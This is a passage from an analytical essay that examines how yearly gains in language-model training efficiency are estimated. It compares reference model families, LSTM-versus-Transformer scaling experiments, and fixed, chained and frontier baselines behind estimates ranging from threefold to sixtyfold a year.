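The Llama-2 line is fitted to three models, and the Phi and Gemma lines to two each. A line through two points always fits perfectly. Of the 21 families, 11 have three models or fewer, and two of those have only one, which is too few to determine a slope.

R² is a poor guide to a slope's precision with so few points. An R² of 0.995 would round to 1.00, yet by the standard formula for a straight-line fit, a slope fitted to three models with that R² has a 95% confidence interval of about ±90%. The interval for the eight OPT models is about ±14%, even though their R² is lower, at 0.98. Llama-2's unrounded R² may be well above 0.995, which would make its interval narrower. Still, a 20% error in one family's slope distorts the result as much as switching from A to B, and three models are rarely enough to rule out an error that large.

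The three models also cover a narrow range of compute. Meta used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train the smallest Llama-2 and ten times as much to train the largest. Ruan and colleagues' plot for AgentBench, a collection of tasks for AI agents, extends to about 10²⁶ FLOP of Llama-2-Chat, the assistant version of Llama-2. That is more than a hundred times the compute of the largest model, and the values in that region rest only on the assumption of a straight line.

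Meta also trained all three sizes on the same two trillion tokens, so the smallest model had 286 tokens per parameter, the middle one 154 and the largest 29. The compute-optimal ratio is about 20. Because the number of tokens per parameter falls as model size increases, the family's line is too steep.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann's scaling law. For Llama-2, the correction turns the tenfold compute step from the smallest model to the largest into a twelvefold one with Hoffmann's unrounded constants, or an eighteenfold one with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The slope falls from 0.52 per tenfold rise in compute to 0.48 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.41 with the refit. The correction therefore depends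 on disputed constants, and with the refit it changes the slope by about as much as the difference between A and B.

OPT has the opposite problem among its largest models. Meta trained the 66-billion-parameter model on fewer than three tokens per parameter and the smallest on over 1,400, so the family hardly has a single training recipe. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for differences in efficiency that may exist within a family.

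### Undisclosed compute and leaked questions

A family can serve as the reference only if its developer has published the parameter counts and training token counts of several models. Even in Ruan and colleagues' table of open models, Mistral and Mixtral have no compute figure. Pimpale and colleagues observed in early 2025 that training compute was no longer public for most frontier models. The available reference families are therefore open and mostly old, and they are far weaker than the new models that people most want to measure.

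Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could attain on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. No Llama-2 model comes near the later score, so its Llama-2 equivalent can only be extrapolated. The equivalent is also less useful when the target model's training compute is undisclosed. One can say that GPT-4 matches a certain number of Llama-2 FLOP, but without knowing how much compute OpenAI used, one cannot work out how much of that came from better methods.

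Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data, distorts the score itself. Suppose leaked problems raise a model's GSM8K score by ten percentage points and change nothing else. GSM8K has a weight of 0.55, so the first component rises by 0.055. The model's equivalent, calculated from that component alone, rises by 28% in Llama-2 units and by a factor of 2.6 in OPT units. If the problems leaked into the reference family's data instead, its line would be too high and every target's equivalent would be too small.

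Ruan and colleagues do not adjust for any of this. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination, but on other benchmarks. They compared 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. If AIME questions had leaked, models released after the competition should do better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores. These models did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring about the average model, but it is little evidence about any particular one.

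### What the successful predictions support

The method needs no new training runs, and 12 well-chosen models are enough to reproduce its main trends for chain of thought. It also predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that earlier researchers had described as "emergent", meaning that ability seemed to appear suddenly at some scale. They fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama-2 and predicted the other 30, except on the two arithmetic tasks, where they lowered the cutoff to make the test harder. The squared errors were four to nine times smaller than when they predicted directly from training compute. But when they varied the cutoff on one of the four tasks, answering questions in Persian, compute gave better predictions overall.

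They also published their predictions in May 2024, before many of the test models existed, and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate, and more accurate than those based on compute, although the one for GSM8K without chain of thought was somewhat off.

Other researchers later got similar results. Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to the older of 38 models and predicted the newer ones. Predictions from the first component had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for log compute. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, held out each of 19 reasoning subtasks in turn and predicted the strongest fifth of the results on it. The method's average squared error, on transformed scores, was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for a law that used only the number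 of parameters. Kearns's own model, which separates size from capability, had an error of 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

All this is evidence for the capability score S and for the curve that turns S into accuracy, but not for the conversion into FLOP. S comes from benchmark scores alone, and expressing it in Llama-2 FLOP or OPT FLOP only relabels the horizontal axis. Every predicted accuracy stays the same, so testing these predictions can't show that one family's units are better than another's or that the Llama-2 slope is right.

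The family's line matters when a forecaster instead predicts a future score from a planned amount of compute. Pimpale and colleagues warn that this would underestimate future models, because one family's line does not include later families' improvements in method.

Kearns also objects that the first component is largely a proxy for model size. If so, an equivalent would mostly measure the target's size. But in Kearns's factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, the number of parameters explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Size clearly matters a lot, but models of the same size still differ considerably on this factor.

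### One slope for every family

Ratios would no longer depend on the reference if all families had the same slope. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, build a scaling law on that assumption. They describe each model by a few skills, and each skill follows

skill = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N · log D

where N is again parameters and D tokens. Only the intercept α_f belongs to the family, and it measures how efficiently the family turns resources into skill. The β values are common to all 30 families in their data. Their reason is practical: with so few models per family, separate slopes are hard or impossible to estimate. They also let each benchmark's curve level off at a floor for guessing, which should remove some of the artificial shallowness seen in OPT.

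Across 12 benchmarks, Polo and colleagues predicted the scores of a family's larger models from its smallest model alone about as well as the alternatives did, or better. The comparison was similar when they used the two smallest models, which is enough to fit a separate slope for each family. This shows that a common slope is a sensible choice for prediction, but not that families share one, because a slope fitted to two models is so noisy that a common slope could predict better even if the true slopes differed.

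The formula also implies that compute alone does not determine a model's score. Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of training tokens, whereas knowledge depends strongly on both. Training with 10²³ FLOP therefore produces better reasoning in a large model with little data than in a small one with a lot. As with Krajewski and colleagues' longer formula, the analyst has to choose how to divide compute between model size and data before stating a single equivalent.

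Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extend this approach to 285 models. They argue that Ruan and colleagues' use of separate coefficients for each family and benchmark leads to a poor fit and weak predictions. The 285 models belong to 170 families, counting assistant versions separately. That is fewer than two models per family on average, so most families have too few models to estimate a slope of their own. Cai and colleagues treat each family's efficiency as a random draw from a common distribution, which lets them attach prediction intervals to their forecasts. Such intervals would be a clear improvement on the single numbers people usually quote as equivalents. They would still leave out the possibility that families improve with compute at different rates, because the statistical model assumes the same rate for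 every family.

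## Measuring new training methods against older ones

Comparing published models can't show whether families improve with compute at different rates, because any two families usually differ in data, size and design. A controlled experiment can separate these effects. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same web text and changed only the method, using the older method as the reference for the newer one. They wanted to know which inventions made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a figure they took from Ho and colleagues' analysis of past models.

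### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a working system and measure how much worse it performs. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and compared how much compute the original and modified versions needed to reach the same loss.

Most components mattered little. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5%. Normalization, a rescaling step that keeps values inside the network in a stable range, mattered more. Placing it before the attention step instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing SGD, an older optimizer, with the now-standard AdamW reduced it by a factor of 1.67.

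Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicts a combined gain of 21.7x, but the measured combined gain was 7.9x. Estimating total progress here by multiplying published gains would therefore have overstated it by a factor of 2.7. The combined gain can be smaller than the product when components overlap. For example, if two changes each halve the compute needed by fixing the same instability, using both saves little more than using one.

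Patel and Han's experiments show a similar shortfall. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 training data was worth a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 model recipe was worth 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but their yearly rate for both changes together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over the six years.

Scale may explain part of the difference. With the new data alone, a model matches the old one using 10¹⁹/12, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The better recipe's gain is then measured at that smaller budget, where it saves only about another fifth. If a recipe helps less at small budgets, its gain shrinks once other improvements have cut the compute, which looks just like an interaction between the recipe and those improvements.

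### Training each design at several sizes

An ablation at one size gives a multiplier, but says nothing about whether the gain changes with compute. For that, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at a range of sizes:

- The modern Transformer has the components that are standard today.
- The "Retro" Transformer is the same except for four components, which they set back to roughly their 2017 state: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule.
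- The LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones.

The Transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues gave each design the same amount of learning-rate tuning, then fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

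In these runs, the two Transformers had nearly equal slopes and the LSTM had a shallower one. Swapping the optimizer barely changed the Transformer's slope. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

Even these numbers depend a little on the curve. The fitted lines give 7.9, while individual training runs give 5.9 for the same comparison.

A gain can also depend on scale even when the new method doesn't have a steeper power law. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with Hoffmann's. They assume that Hoffmann's law for loss is true, calculate the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule, and then calculate how much compute would be needed to reach that loss with Hoffmann's rule. By their formula, the gain is a factor of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost nothing at 10¹⁹,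 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The two rules agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge on either side, so an experimenter who compared them only near that scale would conclude that the choice of rule doesn't matter.

### From small models to the compute of 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to a Transformer built by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's contributes 3.7. The remaining factor of 2.6 covers mixture-of-experts designs and the smaller refinements, scaled down to allow for overlap. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to apportion the gain by their logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent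 changes account for 88% of the total.

The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Comparing the versions shows where the difference arose:

| | First version | Latest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest LSTM, in parameters | 11.2 million | 20.5 million |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to 2017 | 91 | 77 |
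| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer, 2023 | 725 | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's, 2023 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Total, 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The whole reduction comes from the LSTM comparison, and the larger LSTM runs probably caused it. The measured gains rose while the extrapolated gains fell, as they would if the LSTM's line became slightly steeper. The first version's two measured gains imply an LSTM slope of about 0.0655, and the latest version's slope is 0.067. Over such a long extrapolation, a change that small can alter the extrapolated gain by nearly a factor of two.

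Epoch AI criticized the first version for inferring gains at 10²³ FLOP from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The LSTM's own curve has to be extrapolated even further. A 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 model, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. Nobody knows whether an LSTM of that size would follow the curve or could be trained at all. In Mlodozeniec and Frei's tests, curves that fitted the data equally well already disagreed by a factor of 14 or more at 300 times the largest run.

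The earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the total accounts for most of it. This only weakly confirms the earlier estimate, because that estimate could be too high by nearly a factor of ten.

### Growth of 63% a year, or none

Extrapolation affects the size of the measured gain. The choice of reference also affects the gain's growth rate, and would do so even if every curve were exact. A hypothetical company releases a model every year, using the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer recipe with more compute each time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for any token, while a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Gundlach and colleagues take the mixture-of-experts design to be worth a constant factor of two over a dense Transformer.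 The company's methods therefore improve by 0% a year when measured against dense Transformers, although they improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs.

The cause is a difference in slope. With slope a for the reference and a′ for the company's recipe, the two power laws give a gain of k · C^(1 − a/a′), where C is the compute the reference would need. The company's yearly progress is easier to follow in terms of c, the compute it actually spends. Since c is C divided by the gain, substituting gives

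gain = k^(a′/a) · c^(a′/a − 1)

If the company multiplies its compute by r each year, the gain therefore grows by a factor of r^(a′/a − 1) each year.

Suppose compute rises fourfold a year, the LSTM's slope is 0.06 and both Transformers' slopes are 0.09. The exponent is then 0.09/0.06 − 1 = 0.5, and the gain over the LSTM grows by 4^0.5 = 2 each year. If it starts at 20, the equivalents are as follows, in units of the first year's compute:

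| Year | Compute spent | Dense equivalent | Gain over dense | LSTM equivalent | Gain over LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 160 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 1,280 | 80 |

The company invents nothing between the first year and the third. Its models improve because it spends more, but measuring them against the LSTM counts half of the logarithm of that extra spending a second time, as progress in methods. With the measured slopes of 0.067 and 0.093 and the 4.1-fold yearly rise in compute that Gundlach and colleagues use, the rule gives 73% a year, somewhat above their figure of 63%.

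So a high growth rate against a fixed old reference is no evidence that researchers are still finding better methods. The LSTM figure measures how much compute a developer who had never adopted the Transformer would now need, which is not what most people asking about the pace of AI research want to know.

The figure of exactly 0% is less certain than the argument, because it assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is the same at every level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of two from other papers and didn't test it. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain over dense models rises with compute as a power law. For one design, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a model of that design on a trillion tokens. It uses 0.85 billion parameters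 per token and slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same data.

That sevenfold gain also depends on the choice of reference. The dense model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal dense model would have needed roughly a third less compute to reach the same loss, which would reduce the gain to about five, still well above two.

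An earlier comparison, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), found an average gain of about three between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, again rising with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses such results to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of past progress depended on scale. It also cites another estimate, a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely in the size of the gain, but in all of them it grows with compute.

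If the gain is three in the middle of the earlier range and seven at 10²², the company in the example would improve by about 20% a year against dense Transformers instead of 0%. This figure is rough because the two comparisons used different designs. Growth against LSTMs would also rise, so the two references would still give very different rates.

### Whether the LSTM was a fair reference

A badly trained reference makes a new method look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs, but left out dropout. This technique switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it memorizing a small dataset. Removing it lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using eight times as much compute, which matches the Transformer's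 entire advantage at the easier loss target. They also checked that one layer worked better than two at both the smallest and the largest size.

These were sensible choices, but one setting made a factor of eight difference, which suggests that other important settings may remain to be found. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Their Transformer slope agrees with the one Porian and colleagues measured with the same tokenizer, but there is no comparable check on their LSTM slope.

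The extrapolation depends mainly on whether better tuning would help all LSTMs equally. If it lowered the compute every LSTM needs by the same factor, the gain would fall by that factor at every scale and its growth rate would not change. If it helped large LSTMs more, the slope would steepen. Raising the slope from 0.067 to 0.070 halves the growth of the gain over five orders of magnitude of compute, from a factor of 87 to 44, and lowering it to 0.064 doubles the growth to about 184.

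A study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found that changing the design or optimizer hardly affects slopes. The evidence that the LSTM's line is shallower than the Transformer's is fairly good overall, but it is poor for any particular number at 2023 compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also leave out improvements in training data, because they judged the published estimates, a factor of three at most, too uncertain. Patel and Han's factor of 12 suggests that the omission is serious. Their estimate covers a different period and uses benchmarks instead of loss, so it can't simply be multiplied into the 3,360. The gain from better data may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped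 helping at large compute. Unlike the Transformer, a data improvement of that kind would look better against a small-scale reference than against one at the frontier.

### The XLab experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), proposed the division into two kinds of improvement in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a few months before Gundlach and colleagues' paper. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scale. They used the literature to classify well-known advances, then tested five of them on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

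They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a changed model needed to reach the unchanged model's final loss. If it never got there, they compared the two at the changed model's own best loss. The gains were:

| Change | Their class | 50 million | 110 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
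| FlashAttention (faster use of the chip's memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when generating text) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues think these results confirm their framework, since the dependent advances improve with model size and the independent ones help at both sizes. But the combined gain from the independent advances falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size, which conflicts with calling them independent. The dependent advances only go from harmful to neutral. Two sizes so close together can't establish a trend in either class.

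Two entries also conflict with the paper's own rule. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the unchanged model's 3.542, so its gain should be at least 1, but the table lists 0.96. The entry for multi-query attention has the same problem, by a smaller margin. The results on interactions differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues. In the smaller model, the three independent gains multiply to 3.65, close to the 3.48 measured for the three changes together. How much the gains overlap evidently depends on which components one combines.

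The largest gains in the paper come from the literature rather than from these experiments. Sanderson and colleagues credit the Transformer with a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts with a factor of 7 to 11. The Transformer estimate is based on translation tests in the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture, where the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

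Josephson, a member of the group, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), arguing that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The translation figures count against this, because the Transformer's advantage was already clear when even the larger of the two original models used only 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/400,000 of the compute behind DeepSeek V4 Pro. Multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts also first appeared in small models. Multi-query attention is an odd test case, though, because its purpose is to make a finished model more efficient to run, which a comparison of training loss doesn't measure.

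The group concedes in its paper that researchers may first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, and defines the term by where the main benefit appears. Josephson answers a similar objection from Tom Davidson by arguing that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading company's small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that an academic group would miss. That is plausible for today's research, but it doesn't justify the historical claim.

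Discovering a method at small scale is easier than measuring how much it will help at large scale. From Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison, a researcher could have learned that the Transformer was a large improvement, about eightfold, but not that the gain would be in the hundreds at the compute of 2023. Forecasting that gain requires the slopes of both methods, and therefore runs at several sizes with each. Developers have little reason to pay for runs with the old method once they have stopped using it.

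## How yearly progress depends on when the reference is updated

To measure the yearly gain in training efficiency, an analyst compares new methods with an older reference and has to decide how old that reference should be. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Some of that spread comes from noise and the tests, but a good part comes from which reference the analyst chooses and how often they replace it.

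### Fixed, chained and frontier references

An analyst with a fixed reference picks one old recipe, such as the LSTM, and compares every later model with it. An analyst with a chained reference compares each year's methods with those of the year before and multiplies the yearly gains together. An analyst with a frontier reference picks a score instead of a recipe, finds the least compute anyone has used to reach it so far, and measures how fast that record falls.

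Price statistics offer a close parallel. A fixed-base price index tracks the cost of one basket of goods, such as the typical purchases of 2000. After twenty years the basket still contains film cameras and video recorders, so its cost is a poor measure of what shoppers now pay. Statisticians who use a chained index replace the basket every year and multiply the yearly price changes together. A frontier reference is more like finding the lowest current price of a computer as good as the best one of 2000.

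Fixed and chained references disagree when gains depend on scale. Suppose the 2025 recipe needs a third of the compute of the 2024 recipe to reach the score of the best 2025 model, but only a fifth of it to reach the higher score of the best 2026 model. Suppose also that the 2026 recipe needs a third of the compute of the 2025 recipe at that higher score. Against a fixed 2024 reference, the 2026 model's gain is 5 × 3 = 15, or a factor of about 3.9 a year. The chained gain is 3 × 3 = 9, or a factor of 3 a year. The two differ because the chained calculation uses the 2025 recipe's gain at the 2025 score, while the fixed one uses its larger gain at the 2026 score.

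So the 2024 recipe would need fifteen times the compute to match the 2026 model, even though the chained gain is only 9. A chained rate describes the pace of invention, and only a fixed reference gives an equivalent in old-recipe FLOP.

The extreme case is the hypothetical company that releases the same recipe every year with more compute. Its gain over a fixed LSTM doubles each year. With a chained reference, its gain is 1 in every year after the first. A frontier reference shows no progress either, because no later model reaches the first year's score with less compute.

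### Threefold, sixfold and sixtyfold

The threefold figure restates Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time as a yearly rate. They gathered results for over 400 language models, 231 of which had all the information the analysis needed, and compared them by perplexity on Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. Their formula lets methods improve over time but keeps the exponents for parameters and data the same in every year. This assumption makes each year's curve a shifted copy of the previous year's, so fixed and chained references must give the same result.

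They also tried three versions in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the main version, so they could not tell from the data whether the curves are parallel. The original 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly gain of a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. According to Epoch AI, updated data widened the interval for the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5 to 64.

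Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They gave each of 179 models a single capability score S, estimated jointly from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

S = k · ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is the gain in score from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each, because models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, every model's score and compute give its b. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9.

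The reference here is a straight line with a slope borrowed from Llama, and the result is very sensitive to that slope. If frontier scores rise by ΔS a year while compute grows by a factor G, then b rises by ΔS − k · ln G, and the yearly gain is

e^(ΔS/k) / G

The slope sits in the denominator of an exponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier scores rose by 0.55 a year. With that figure and an illustrative G of 4.5, the formula comes close to their results for each family:

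| Source of the slope | k | Gain by the formula | Gain they report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 4 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22 | 20 |

A shallow slope implies that little of the progress came from compute and more of it from methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1's slope is so low. They trust it less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it. Together, the intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50.

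The Llama 2 slope, by contrast, is too steep because the ratio of data to parameters varies across the family. A correction of about a fifth, like the one Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply on Ruan and colleagues' scale, would lower k to about 0.16 and double the yearly gain from 3.5 to about 7.

Fitting a single slope to the same scores for all models with known compute, regardless of family, gave a slope of 0.22 and a gain of 2.7 a year. This slope is probably too steep, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and built with better methods. A regression on both compute and release date gave a gain of 20, but the two rise so closely together that the regression cannot separate their effects well.

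The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which uses a frontier reference. Scher measured capability with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks, and took compute figures from Epoch AI. For each index score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for the least compute used to reach it, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The median slope corresponds to a 16-fold fall in compute a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, corresponds to a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60.

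The line for an index score of 45 points raises the weighted average from about 25 to 57 but barely changes the median. Six models set records at that score within seven months of 2025, and their line falls 30,000-fold a year. The first was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with much less, though methods could not plausibly have improved that much in a week.

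The method also favours errors in one direction, because a compute estimate that is too low sets a record, whereas one that is too high usually drops out. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because of a couple of wrong database entries. Scher also used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so a recent model can make up for less training by using more compute on each answer.

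Still, the compute needed to reach a given capability sometimes falls very fast. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released it seven and a half months later, and got better scores, which is a 40-fold fall per year. The two base models, which had no reasoning training, were also close in ability, so longer reasoning is not the whole explanation. But Scher chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

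| | Data | Reference | Test | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023 | One curve, shifted each year | Perplexity | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (updated 95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 12 of them for the slope | Line with the average Llama slope | Joint score from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
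| Scher, 2025 | Models of 2023–2025 with fairly reliable compute figures | Least compute so far at each score | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 (Scher's 80% interval around a best guess of 20) |

### Real disagreements and different questions

The threefold and sixfold estimates are compatible. Their intervals overlap almost completely. They also cover different years, and perplexity leaves out the later training stages that have contributed much of the recent progress on benchmarks.

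Scher's estimate measures something different again, which Scher calls "catch-up" progress. This is how quickly the compute needed to reach a score falls after someone first reaches it. Later developers know that the score is attainable, and they can train on the outputs of the model that got there first, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT with 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold in catching up, but it does not help anyone surpass BERT. It should therefore count in an estimate of how soon a small developer could match today's best model, but not in a forecast of how good next year's best model will be.

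Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason, while Scher chose to keep them. Putting the distilled models back only lowered Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate from sixfold to fivefold, perhaps because developers often do not disclose distillation and some distilled models were already in the data.

Scher disagrees with Ho, Denain and colleagues about which calculation to trust. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a frontier reference on their own scores and got yearly gains of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they moved the result to an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher objects that their preferred method has no more data behind it, since its slope is based on 12 models. Both criticisms are fair. The two medians from frontier references, 10 and 16, are reasonably close, and the evidence for a rate near these is better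 than the evidence for 60.

The practical disagreement is also smaller than the argument about methods suggests. A commenter on Scher's post thought the wide range of slopes showed that the method was unreliable. Yet when both forecast how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the next year, Scher expected a factor of 20 and the commenter about 13.

### Old inventions counted as new progress

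None of these estimates separates new inventions from old ones that became more valuable as training runs grew. In a forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the eight-month halving time comes mostly from counting the added value of old inventions as new progress. The argument rests on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have been worth less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year.

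A commenter replied that Ho and colleagues' regression might not contain this mistake, because their data include many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. This is right in principle, but the commenter added that date and compute are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes has identified a real weakness but hasn't shown how much of the threefold rate it accounts for.

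Byrnes also checks this account against progress at a single score over seven years. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy's small open model nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about one six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for methods and data, or 1.9 a year. This rate is far below Scher's median, but GPT-2's score is also far below any that Scher's models reached.

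Chained references can also overstate progress if analysts count only the gains. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Measured against the previous month, this is a 1.5-fold gain, but utilization has only returned to where it started, and the company has already counted the extra chips as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included such gains when he guessed in 2025 that better methods contributed about a fourfold improvement a year.

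In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author on both the threefold and the sixfold estimates, accepted much of the criticism. If methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs. Ho thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale each explain part of the high rates, and that almost all existing estimates were therefore misleading about what drives progress.

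Ho's best guess was still tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One reason is that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and applying old inventions at larger scale cannot explain that. Another is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

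### A fixed reference at small scale

An experiment can separate methods from compute by holding compute constant. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one openly published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 text consists of about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To build collections like the 2025 one, researchers start with scrapes of the whole web and train a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

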